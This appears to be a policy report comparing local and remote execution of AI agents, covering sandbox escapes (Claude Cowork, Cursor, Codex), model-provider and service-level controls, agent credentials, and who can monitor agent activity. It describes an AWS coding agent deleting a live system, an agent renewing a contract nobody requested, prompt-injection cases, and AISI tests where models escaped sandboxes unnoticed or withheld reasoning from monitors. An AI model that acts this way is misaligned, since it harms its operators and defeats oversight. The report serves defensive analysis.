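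The flaw that researchers reported in July 2026 is better evidence for remote execution. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how the security company Accomplish AI got Cowork to read and write files across a Mac, far outside the folder the user had connected, without a permission prompt appearing. Cowork shared much more of the Mac's disk with the virtual machine than the user had selected, and a bug in the virtual machine's operating system let the agent get past the permissions that were supposed to hide the rest. In May, Anthropic had said that Cowork's original design let the agent see almost nothing on the computer outside the connected folder.

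Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. A later version ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* notes that people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they change their settings. The researchers suggested sharing only the connected folders. An agent that took over the virtual machine could then reach little on the Mac, so the flaw does not rule out running agents in local virtual machines.

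Where an agent runs can matter when a boundary fails. An agent that breaks out of a local virtual machine may reach the user's own files and keys, while one that breaks out of a remote machine may reach the operator's infrastructure and, if the separation is poor, other customers. Anthropic says that its security work on claude.ai was mostly about protecting its infrastructure and other customers. A break-out on the laptop is probably worse for the bookkeeper, but one in the data centre could be worse for the operator of a service with millions of users.

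In the same month, researchers escaped the sandboxes of other local agents, the coding tools Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to The Next Web. They did so without breaking the sandboxes, because in each case the software around the sandbox trusted the agent too much. A laptop has many other programs, and even a sound sandbox can fail if one of them carries out the agent's instructions.

### Cowork's move to the cloud

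The dates don't settle whether Cowork's move to the cloud was an admission that local containment had failed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026) dates the expansion to 7 July, and Notebookcheck reports that cloud execution became the default with it. Accomplish AI published its findings on 23 July, though Anthropic may have known of them earlier. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason to move, because users had previously had to keep the desktop app open while Cowork worked.

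Local execution has become harder to choose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, users on its Pro and Max plans can run only tasks they started on the device before 6 October 2026 locally. The company's newer interface, which combines Cowork with ordinary chat, has no local option. Businesses with existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally, and their administrators can turn cloud sessions off.

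The cloud version has some of the protections in NVIDIA's design. Its network filter is outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reconfigure it, and the keys to connected services never enter the sandbox. But Anthropic runs the environment, so an employer still can't monitor it with its own EDR software. A cloud session can also access connected folders on the bookkeeper's laptop through the desktop app, with a permission check on each request, so an attacker who takes over the session may still get at the receipts.

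So the practical case for local agents is weaker, but it still holds. Engineers can isolate an agent on a laptop well enough to stop many attacks, and this may be the better choice for work that depends on local files. The Cowork flaw makes it hard to recommend local agents to people who can't check the isolation themselves and have nobody to check it for them. These people would also find it hardest to arrange a managed workspace, unless they rent one from a company like Anthropic.

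### Privacy and working offline

When Cowork runs in the cloud, any local file it opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing. Anthropic promises business customers that it won't train Claude on this data. Customers wouldn't need that promise if the agent ran entirely on the device. Nous Research makes Hermes Agent, which runs continuously on users' machines. The company's chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, welcomed MXC in Microsoft's announcement as a foundation for "private, on-device agents."

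Supporters of remote workspaces can reasonably reply that most local agents are hybrids, so the bookkeeper's invoices leave the laptop anyway. They can add that a hijacked agent also threatens privacy. In Accomplish AI's demonstration, the agent could read the user's private files because it was on the same Mac.

The privacy argument is therefore mostly an argument for local models. Moving a fully local agent to a remote workspace would expose data that is otherwise private. This may not matter much for an employee working on the employer's accounts, since the employer is entitled to the data and can run the workspace itself. It matters more to someone sorting medical letters at home, who would have to trust a company to keep its promises and keep intruders out.

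Working offline also requires a local model, because an agent on a disconnected laptop can't reach a model in a data centre. With a suitable local model, the agent could sort files or write code on a train, but it couldn't check the bookkeeper's email. A remote agent keeps working when the laptop is off, which is probably more valuable for many office workers because their accounts are already online.

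The exceptions are places with poor or deliberately restricted connections, such as a ship or a secure laboratory. NVIDIA's design could serve some of them with a managed workstation on site. A distant data centre could not serve them, so a government that generally required agents to run in one would need to allow for such places.

### Freedom from a provider's decisions

Cowork is a small example of how users depend on a provider's decisions. Anyone who chose it because it ran on the desktop has seen Anthropic change the default and then, on some plans, remove the choice for new tasks. The change may have made most users safer, but Anthropic made the decision, and users who disliked it could only stop using the product.

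Losing the model is more serious, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 illustrates. Running the agent loop on a user's own device protects only partly against that. OpenClaw's users can switch to another provider or to a model on their own hardware and keep their agent's records and settings. But if no other model is good enough for the work, the agent is of little use wherever its loop runs.

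Supporters of managed workspaces can't promise to remove this dependence on the operator, because they want the operator to be able to cut an agent off. An operator that can stop a hijacked agent can also stop one whose user has merely annoyed it. Supporters can propose rules for using this power, such as requiring the operator to give reasons and to let users take their data elsewhere. That seems reasonable for routine disputes, but in an emergency the operator would have to act first and explain later, and some users would lose access by mistake.

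It matters a great deal who holds an agent's kill switch. An employer can already close its staff's accounts, so a kill switch on their work agents gives it little new power. But if the law required everyone to run agents in an approved workspace, a company or public authority could stop an individual's agent, and that person could not lawfully run one at home instead. Anyone proposing such a law should explain how people could appeal.

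### Putting everyone's agents under a few operators

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to deal with much of the online world through agents. They distinguish "platform agents", controlled by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce or by firms trying to replace them, from "agent advocates", controlled by their users. They argue that platform agents would deepen surveillance, make it harder to leave a service and strengthen already dominant companies. For instance, an agent that orders the bookkeeper's office supplies might favour shops that pay its operator, and the order would still look sensible to the bookkeeper.

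This argument is about who controls an agent, which doesn't always depend on where it runs. Copilot could run entirely on a laptop and still be a platform agent, because Microsoft designs it and also makes the operating system that contains it. An agent advocate could run on a rented server. Kapoor and colleagues call for broad public access to computing power, capable models that the platforms don't own, common standards that let agents work with different services, and regulation of the market. Someone could accept all of this and still want agents to run in remote environments, provided users could choose who ran them.

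That proviso would be hard to meet under a rule for everyone. Large employers can run their own workspaces, but individuals and small firms would have to rent them from suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, which already offer them. The cost of meeting the government's security requirements would favour big suppliers. Supporters of the rule might propose public workspaces or a duty to let customers move between suppliers. Both are possible, but without them the rule would probably give a few companies more power over how people use agents.

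In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They say such policies are difficult to enforce and create single points of failure, because a weakness in one widely used model affects everything built on it. They compare this risk to the worms that spread among Windows computers in the 2000s, when so many machines had the same flaws. They would rather help society withstand and recover from misuse, whoever has the technology.

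They argue against restricting access to AI, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to where agents run. A single flaw or bad decision could affect millions of people if their agents all ran in one company's workspaces, but this can also happen when agents run on people's own devices. The half a million Macs in Accomplish AI's estimate were in separate homes and offices, and they shared a flaw because they ran the same product. Variety in the software protects against this, and running agents locally provides it only if people use different agents.

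A central operator can also fix flaws on its own servers without waiting for each customer to act. People who kept Cowork on their Macs had to change the settings themselves. Supporters of workspaces can also argue that restoring a backup doesn't undo a data leak.

Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour don't depend on where the agent runs. They argue that the main defences against misuse should be in the systems that attackers target. An email provider that catches fraudulent messages protects the recipients whether the agent that wrote them ran in a data centre, on a managed laptop or on a computer that no overseer knew about.

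## The case for controlling model access and protected services instead

Most agents depend on one organisation to run the model and another to run the service on which the agent acts, such as a bank, an email system or a company's own purchasing software. Each organisation can control the agent's access to what it runs, whether the agent loop is on a laptop or in a data centre.

Governance researchers have mostly written about controlling access to models, and security engineers about controlling access to protected services. Few of them set out to argue against remote workspaces, but together their proposals amount to a serious alternative. If both controls worked well, moving everyone's agents off users' devices might not be worth the trouble.

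### What the model provider can see and stop

A hybrid agent must call its model provider to choose each action. A task with two hundred tool calls, made one at a time, gives the provider about two hundred chances to record the request, refuse it or close the account. If the provider closes the account, the agent stops at its next step.

Providers already have most of the tools for this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI at the point of inference and found that fifteen rest on technology that at least one major provider uses commercially. Providers link each request to an account, count the text going in and out, limit how fast a customer can send requests, and filter what the model produces. Anthropic's usage policy allows its staff to slow, suspend and finally terminate a customer's access if the customer breaks the rules.

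The records have gaps. According to documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI also offers arrangements that leave a customer's content out of the logs. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want that, but it may leave investigators with little content to review later.

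A provider also sees only what the loop sends it. If the model generates a command to run a program already on the laptop, the provider sees the command and any output the loop sends back, but not what else the program does.

Ansari rated thirteen of the twenty measures adequate against a user with few resources, only three against a user with a state's resources, and none against a state that operates the AI system itself. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person independently checked the readiness ratings for seven of the measures and agreed exactly on five.

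### Finding agents through their network traffic

The first gate may also help outsiders find undisclosed agents. Bollinger and colleagues describe traffic to inference providers as the most reliable detection point currently available. One of their interviewees said that a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that some designs need 72 or more. Few organisations can run such a model themselves, so agents that rely on frontier models must contact one of a small number of providers. On a network, that contact appears as a lookup of the provider's address followed by a pattern of connections.

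The evidence for this finding is thin. The paper's work on infrastructure draws on four expert interviews, and the phrase "single most reliable detection strategy" came from one cybersecurity director. Other interviewees were less hopeful. A security engineer recalled years of attempts to automatically flag unusual server and browser behaviour, and said "we never really succeeded at that". A software engineer thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people.

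Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that so many developers now use these services that only traffic of unusual scale or timing stands out. The connections are also encrypted, so someone watching the network can tell that a laptop is exchanging data with Anthropic, but not whether its agent is sorting invoices or writing malware.

An employer can still use this signal effectively, because it knows which providers its staff are supposed to use and can investigate connections to any others. A government monitoring a whole country's traffic would see millions of ordinary connections and would need the providers' help to tell which ones mattered. Providers are therefore better placed to check agents than anyone watching their traffic from outside.

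### Customer checks by compute providers

The first proposals to give such companies legal duties focused on compute providers, which rent out chips, rather than companies that sell access to a model. Some companies do both. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed using compute providers as intermediaries in regulating frontier AI. In Ansari's summary, they would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules.

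*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an earlier paper by Ansari, describes customer checks like those that banks make, in which the provider would establish who a customer is, who ultimately owns it, who its key staff are and why it wants the computing power. Egan and Heim, who proposed such checks for advanced AI, suggested that providers also count each customer's use of chips and raise a warning as it nears a legal threshold. The provider wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code. However, it would see only its own share of the customer's work, and a customer whom one provider turns away could split the work among several others.

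The United States has since moved towards customer checks, mainly through export controls. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, called for US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in 2025. His administration also declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. But Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration applied many of the same customer checks case by case. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed some chip exports to China only if the recipient screened who could use the chips remotely.

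A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

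The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chips' combined speed, or roughly 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading work across sites.

Governments can make compute providers check their customers, at least the large foreign ones, but overseeing agents would take much more. A fraudster with a hundred agents would use far less computing power than the rule covers, and would probably buy access to a model rather than rent chips. A rule for agents would therefore have to apply to model providers, whose customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Ansari thinks the same kinds of duties could apply there, but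 points out that nobody has worked out how they would operate.

### Authorising each action at the service

The second gate is a check on what the agent is trying to do, rather than on who is using the model. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) sets out a detailed design for this, called the Host Governance Contract. It separates the runtime, which plans and coordinates the agent's work, from the host, which holds the organisation's permissions and controls access to its protected resources. The agent submits an exact request, and the host decides whether to allow it and, if so, carries it out. The agent never holds the credentials, as with NVIDIA's credential proxy.

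For a purchase order, the host first locks the details that matter, such as the supplier, the amount and the delivery address. It then checks separately whether the employee has standing permission to place such orders and whether this order needs someone's approval. The host can allow the order, deny it or make it wait. An approval covers only the order with those details, so if the agent changes the amount, the order needs a new decision.

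Just before sending the order, the host checks again that nobody has withdrawn the permission. It then uses up a one-time right to send that order, so one approval can't produce two orders.

Majid designed the contract for companies that want to switch between suppliers of agents without losing track of approvals and unfinished work. The contract also supports the argument that where an agent runs matters less. The host doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it has done, so the same checks work for an agent on a laptop and one in a data centre.

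However, the design works only if the agent has no other way to reach the protected service. If the bookkeeper's browser is logged in to the purchasing system, an agent on the same laptop could use the browser. Majid acknowledges that a local coding agent with broad access to commands or the network may be able to bypass the host.

The contract is still a design, with thirteen proposed tests but no reported implementation. Companies can already buy parts of it. For example, Amazon's AgentCore has a gateway that can block tool calls that break a company's policy, although in log-only mode it records its decisions without blocking anything.

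### Agent identities and short-lived credentials

A service can apply special rules to agents only if it can recognise them. When an agent logs in with a bookkeeper's password, the service can't distinguish the agent from the bookkeeper. Chan and colleagues (2024) examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as remedies in *Visibility into AI Agents*. In 2025 they extended this work to the shared infrastructure that agents would need, including ways to tie an agent's actions to a responsible person and to report incidents.

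Bollinger and colleagues relay the point that incident reports are particularly valuable for agents on people's own machines, because no intermediary is watching those agents. A business that receives a strange order from one may be the only outsider to know that anything happened. For now, someone at the business has to notice the problem and choose to report it, and no government or company has committed to investigating.

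OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) advises companies to give each agent its own identity, separate from the employee's. When an employee starts a task, the company's systems create a token that ties the task to that employee and that agent, and sets out what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one action. The affected service then decides for itself whether to allow the action. A thief could do much less with one of these credentials than with the bookkeeper's password.

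OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate steps. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. If a company's only emergency control is a kill switch on the agent's machine, it could stop the agent but leave its credentials valid elsewhere.

The guide covers agents on company devices, on company servers and on a provider's platform. OpenAI sells access to models and would like companies to use agents in all these places. But it doesn't treat permission checks as sufficient, and also recommends limiting the files, programs and network connections an agent can reach, wherever the agent runs.

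### A purchase order through both gates

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent on a laptop to order ten office chairs for $3,000. The bookkeeper may place orders of up to $1,000 alone but needs a manager's approval for larger ones. The company has built its purchasing system broadly as Majid and OpenAI recommend.

The agent loop sends the request and the company's account key to the model provider. The provider checks the key, applies its filters and records the call as far as its agreement with the company allows. It has no reason to refuse an order for chairs and doesn't know the bookkeeper's spending limit. The model chooses a supplier and replies with a request to create the order.

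The loop passes this to the purchasing system, using a credential that only lets the agent propose orders for this task. The system holds the order because it exceeds the bookkeeper's limit, and the manager then approves it.

Before the system sends the order, the agent reads the supplier's delivery page, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to change the delivery address, and the model follows it. The provider's filters might catch this, but a new address for some chairs looks harmless. The purchasing system doesn't have to recognise the attack, because changing the address voids the earlier approval and the manager has to review the order again. A hurried manager may approve it anyway, and Majid concedes that a precise record of approvals can't prevent that.

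Suppose the manager spots the problem and the agent resubmits the order with the right address. The manager approves it and the system sends it, but the connection fails before the supplier confirms, so the agent tries to order the chairs again. Under Majid's design, the system treats the result of the corrected order as unknown and holds the new one until it has evidence of what happened. It checks with the supplier, finds the corrected order and drops the duplicate.

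If the security team becomes suspicious partway through, it can ask the provider to cut the agent off, or it can revoke the agent's purchasing credential. Cutting off the company's account would stop every agent that uses it, while revoking the credential would stop only the purchases. Neither step would cancel an order the supplier has already received.

The purchasing system can protect only what passes through it. If the hidden instruction had been to upload the laptop's passwords, as in the poisoned invoice, the system would have received nothing to check. The provider might still have noticed the command in the model's output.

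### Agents that avoid the gates

A fully local agent doesn't need a model provider, so no provider can log its work or cut it off. Its user can also choose a model that rarely refuses. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 online collections of open-weight models modified to weaken their safety training, with 43 million downloads between them. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. How much this weakens control over model access depends on how much useful work local models can do.

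Some people will instead run an open-weight model on a rented server. They avoid the model provider but still depend on a compute provider, which knows who is paying and how many chips they use. But the compute provider would usually have little reason to look closely at a customer who rents only a few chips.

The second gate still applies to all of these agents. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment whichever model the agent uses. This makes the second gate more robust than the first, but it protects only the services that have one.

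Nobody seems to have counted the services that can check an agent's identity and authority for each action, but they are probably a small minority. Majid's contract has no reported implementation, and a proposed internet standard for agent authentication that OpenAI cites is still a draft. Most websites recognise only an account. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that a local agent leaves the same traces as a person using the same computer and browser, so a website would struggle to apply a special rule to the agent. The website could still apply limits to everyone, such as a daily cap on transfers or a delay before the first payment to a new recipient.

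Even a service with good checks can let through a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that its company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, in which case the payment system would not block the payment. But the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

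OpenAI proposes tying permission to the task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. That works if the payment system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary invoice. Email is harder to control because an agent that may write to clients can send one of them a misleading message, and the email system would need knowledge of the business to detect the problem.

### Where the gates can replace a remote workspace

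A check at a service can often replace remote execution when the main danger is a specific action taken through that service, such as making a payment, changing an official record or releasing new software. The check works wherever the agent runs and also catches some human mistakes and fraud. A small firm that keeps its accounts online might get more protection from spending limits and approval rules than from renting a remote workspace for each employee.

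This advantage is even bigger for a rule that covers a whole society. Governments already regulate banks, and could require them to check agents' payments without telling anyone where to run software. The many services that nobody licenses are harder to regulate. For those, a government would have to rely on common standards or make the services liable for the harm they let through.

Controlling model access is a weaker substitute for managed environments. The provider can refuse plainly dangerous requests and cut off customers who keep making them, including criminals working from home, whom an employer's workspace wouldn't stop. But the provider doesn't know what each employer permits. A law that made providers judge every task would also reduce privacy, since Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users more than monitoring a model's training does.

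Controlling access to the model and to protected services does little to protect the files and passwords on the machine where the agent runs. An agent that can run code there needs a sandbox, whether local or remote. A remote workspace can also make the controls on a protected service, such as a purchasing system, harder to bypass if the service accepts connections only from that workspace.

An employer with a limited budget should probably start by adding checks to the services where a mistake would do the most harm. Those checks would still protect the company if some staff ran agents outside the workspace.

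## Who can see what an agent does once it runs remotely

The case for managed workspaces depends on an overseer being able to see the acts that matter, which requires access to the records in the data centre. If the bookkeeper's agent moves from the laptop to a machine the employer administers, the employer will probably see more than before. If a software vendor administers the machine instead, the vendor will see more and the employer may see less.

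### What each party can see

The table extends Bollinger and colleagues' analysis of the traces that agents leave in each configuration. They focus on what outsiders can observe, so the columns for the user and the cloud host are partly inferences from how such products generally work. The last column assumes a regulator with no legal power to demand records.

| Configuration | User | Employer | Model provider | Cloud host | Outside regulator |
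|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise | Results, and any steps the employer chooses to show | Prompts, tool calls and results, in its own logs | Each call to the model, unless the customer turns logging off | Computing use, billing and network traffic | Almost nothing, unless somebody exposes a log by mistake |
| Embedded in a vendor's online service | Results, and the steps the product displays | A filtered view of its own staff's activity | Each call to the model, or everything if it is also the vendor | Computing use, billing and network traffic | The vendor's general security, but not what its agents do |
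| Hybrid | The agent's actions, if the user watches | What its device software records, plus any transcripts the provider supplies | Whatever the agent loop sends, but not the rest of the machine | Only the provider's side of the traffic | Connections to a model provider, if it can watch the network |
| Fully local | Whatever the machine records | What its device software records, if it manages the machine | Nothing | Nothing | Almost nothing, apart from code or data that the agent makes public |

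An employer sees the most when it runs the agent in its own cloud environment, as NVIDIA recommends. When the agent is embedded in a vendor's product, the vendor sees the most instead. Only the vendor can compare activity across its clients, so in an attack on fifty of them, each company might see only one odd event.

Cloud-hosted enterprise agents and fully local ones are both nearly invisible to outsiders. Unlike local agents, however, cloud agents leave a detailed record that a regulator with the right legal powers could demand. One practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

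Some of the best public evidence of AI misbehavior so far has come from users. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that people shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or circumventing safeguards. This method depends on users noticing what an AI does and posting it, and they see less when an agent works overnight in a vendor's cloud.

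### What employers lost when Cowork moved

Claude Cowork's move to Anthropic's servers in July 2026 shows how the ability to see what an agent does can pass from one party to another. According to *The Insider Has Left the Building* (Mehta, 2026), OpenAI had made a similar change a few weeks earlier. Its Workspace Agents run on a schedule in ChatGPT's cloud and keep working after the user closes the laptop. The security company Aona points out that when such an agent reads a company's customer records, the data flows through OpenAI's infrastructure, perhaps when no employee is watching.

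Mehta complains that an employer's existing tools can't track these agents. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors users' devices, but the agent no longer runs on one. Network tools do little better, because the agent's traffic passes between two outside clouds and carries valid credentials.

This complaint is broadly right, but employers lost less visibility than it implies, because Cowork's local virtual machine had already hidden much of Cowork's work from EDR. Two months earlier, Cyberhaven's *Endpoint AI Agents* (2026) had made the opposite complaint, calling agents on users' devices the "new security blind spot". Cyberhaven and Mehta's company, Cequence, both sell security software. Cequence sells a gateway that checks agents' requests, and Mehta's post ends by recommending such a gateway.

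Mehta imagines an agent copying a company's entire contact database after a prompt injection, but cites no real case. The closest public example is a demonstration, not an attack on a real company. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an email and got ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send data from a connected Gmail account to an outside address. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own device and network would have shown no sign of the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

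Suppose the bookkeeper starts a Cowork task from a phone, and a poisoned invoice makes the agent email the client list to a stranger. Anthropic's servers handle every step, so the laptop's EDR software records nothing. The employer's own mail system does record a message from the bookkeeper's account, but that record won't show why the agent sent it and may not even show that an agent was involved.

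### What the providers offer in return

Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (the interface a customer's security staff use to retrieve records) once did not cover Cowork, the software vendor MintMCP reported at the time. Anthropic has since added Cowork to the Compliance API, a change that its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says "closes a gap". Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the coverage of local Claude Code sessions to 11 August, five weeks after Cowork's move.

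The interface returns prompts, answers, tool calls and their results. For the bookkeeper's phone task, the transcript should include the email the agent sent, but it might not include the instruction that caused it. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that cloud transcripts include only the text of files, so a PDF the model read as a document could be missing. The transcripts also leave out the model's reasoning.

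Employers can also get a live feed through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending activity logs to a central system. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the feed is off until an administrator sets it up, and current versions leave out the text of prompts and answers by default. An administrator can turn the text on for most sessions that start in the desktop app, but not for those that start on the web or a phone. In the bookkeeper's case, the feed would show that the agent had used a tool, when it did so, and whether a person had approved the action, but not what the email said.

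Administrators can also set some limits in advance. Anthropic lets them set access by team and tool permissions by department, so an employer could stop the accounts department's agents from sending email. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a stronger measure called inference hooks, which send each prompt they cover to the employer's own security server. The server can block the prompt before the model answers.

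An employer that relies on the Compliance API gets transcripts of Claude Code sessions that run on a user's laptop, but not of those that run in Anthropic's cloud. The API also omits sessions that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic assembles the laptop transcripts on its own servers from the calls the laptop makes to the model, without installing anything on the device.

OpenAI seems to have the reverse arrangement. The security firm PromptArmor quotes the company as saying that "usage in local environments is not available" through OpenAI's compliance interface, so an employer might be able to retrieve more when Codex runs in the cloud. For local Codex, OpenAI describes separate logs of the agent's activity and settings that users cannot override. Who can read the record of a cloud agent's work varies by product, so an employer has to check each one.

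### Collecting records from laptops

An employer can keep a central record of what agents do even when they run on users' devices. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber has done this on more than 7,200 machines. Once an hour, a small program on each machine reads the files in which coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code save their sessions. It reconstructs the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and any reasoning the coding tool saved, then sends them to a central system. Each run takes less than a fifth of a second.

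The reasoning matters because ordinary EDR software records that an agent wrote a file or opened a connection, but not what the user had asked for. If the user asks for a summary of a support ticket and the agent reads secret keys, the mismatch is obvious only to someone who can see both the request and the action. Over ten months, Uber's system found hundreds of passwords and keys that had accidentally left the company's network.

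Li and colleagues considered a gateway of the kind Mehta recommends and concluded that it would record requests to models and tools but miss much of the context on the machine. However, a gateway can block a request immediately, while hourly collection can only reveal damage after it has happened. Uber added separate checks that block leaks of passwords and keys as they happen.

This is good evidence that an employer can see agents on laptops, but not that it always can, because the program reads records on the same machine as the agent. An attacker who controlled the laptop could presumably alter or delete those records before the next collection. A log that the employer keeps outside a remote workspace is much harder to alter, which is probably the best argument for running agents centrally to see what they do.

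Uber's program also covers only the tools Uber knows about. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find any agent on a Windows machine, including scripts that employees write themselves. Network equipment can detect an encrypted connection but not which program opened it. Lists of installed software miss a script of a few dozen lines. Watching behaviour is of limited help because agents and ordinary software installers both contact outside services and run commands.

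The researchers tested this with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, some of which behaved exactly like the agents but contacted a non-AI service. Two rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged all of these imitations. The researchers' detector, which also identifies the outside service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. But it caught an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three, and it missed agents that ran very briefly. The test used a single workstation, so it is a better guide to the kinds of agent a detector misses than to how many it would miss in a real company.

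Detectors on laptops can't find agents that run in a vendor's cloud, because those agents leave no trace on the laptop. A managed workspace's logs also don't record unapproved agents running on an employee's laptop. An employer that adopts workspaces still needs to monitor its laptops, and any comparison of remote and local agents should include the cost of that monitoring.

### What a complete record can miss

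Even when every action is recorded, a person or a program still has to recognise the harmful ones. Companies increasingly use a second AI model to read the agent's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning. The July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described such reasoning as a promising but imperfect source of warning that developers could easily lose.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found signs of that loss, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before their release. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving something out of it when told to. In simulations with weak sandboxes, they escaped without alerting a monitor more often than earlier models did, though the monitor could read only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,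 the technical paper behind the findings by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that some of the properties useful for monitoring are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

AISI still considers monitoring useful despite these results, though its *Technical primer* (2026) calls the limits of many techniques "poorly understood". 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the tests, reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. It adds that models still struggle to keep something out of very long reasoning, and that AISI gives no figure for how often they do this in ordinary use.

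Moving an agent to a data centre can affect who gets to read its model's reasoning, though it doesn't make the model write more of it down. Anthropic leaves this reasoning out of the transcripts it supplies, so an employer that relies on them has to judge the agent by its actions and answers, much like the monitor in AISI's sandbox test. Anthropic is better placed to read the reasoning, which is a good reason for employers to want providers to run their own monitors and pass on the warnings.

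Some harmful actions look normal because the agent has permission to take them. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, received a routine request to fix a bug. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues treat the outage as a small-scale version of a wider danger, in which an agent drifts from what an institution wants while using only the access it was given. They expect infrastructure traces to be less useful here because all the access is authorised. Hyrax similarly complains that Anthropic's transcripts show what an agent did but can't confirm that the access it used was properly granted.

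### Volume, deletion and gaps

Uber's agents produce more than 10,000 sessions a day, which is too many for people to read and expensive to examine closely with a powerful model. Li and colleagues therefore use a cheap model to flag suspicious activity and a more capable one to investigate it. In a test with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks, their system raised no false alarms but caught only 67% of the attacks, even with a detailed record to work from.

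They accepted those misses because false alarms are a burden. The worst of the rival systems they tested wrongly flagged 40 of the 260 harmless tasks. At that rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would get about 1,500 false alarms. Even a system that flagged none of the 260 could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 100 a day. More logging makes this problem worse unless the company also gets better at sorting what it collects.

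How long a record lasts depends on the product and the customer's settings. Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default, but for only 30 days if the customer has set up its account for American health-privacy rules. Cloud transcripts have no default limit, and some disappear when a user deletes the chat that started them. The simpler audit log that administrators can download goes back 180 days and contains no conversations.

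Some customers arrange to have no record. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs entirely, and Anthropic's interface returns nothing for local sessions under a zero-retention agreement. A regulator would struggle to distinguish a customer protecting confidential material from one that wants no evidence of what its agents did.

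In its guidance for administrators, Anthropic warns that a company can't later fill in records from before it turned on the Compliance API. It also warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". Small firms may find the second warning harder to act on, because many have nobody whose job is to read security logs.

### Privacy law and watching staff

A transcript of an agent's work can also show what the employee directing it asked, how often, and which suggestions they approved without reading. It may contain clients' details too. Anthropic advises customers to treat transcripts as sensitive because nothing masks any passwords or personal data in them, so the central log store also needs protection.

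EU data-protection law applies to records of identifiable staff. An employer needs a lawful reason to collect them, must tell staff, and should collect no more than the purpose requires. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his private messages and then dismissed him. One of its reasons was that the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had warned him in advance. American employers generally have more freedom to monitor staff.

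These rules don't forbid logging what agents do, but they make recording everything a poor policy. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect very little. It never reads the content of anyone's work, so it can establish that an agent is present but not what the agent is doing. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

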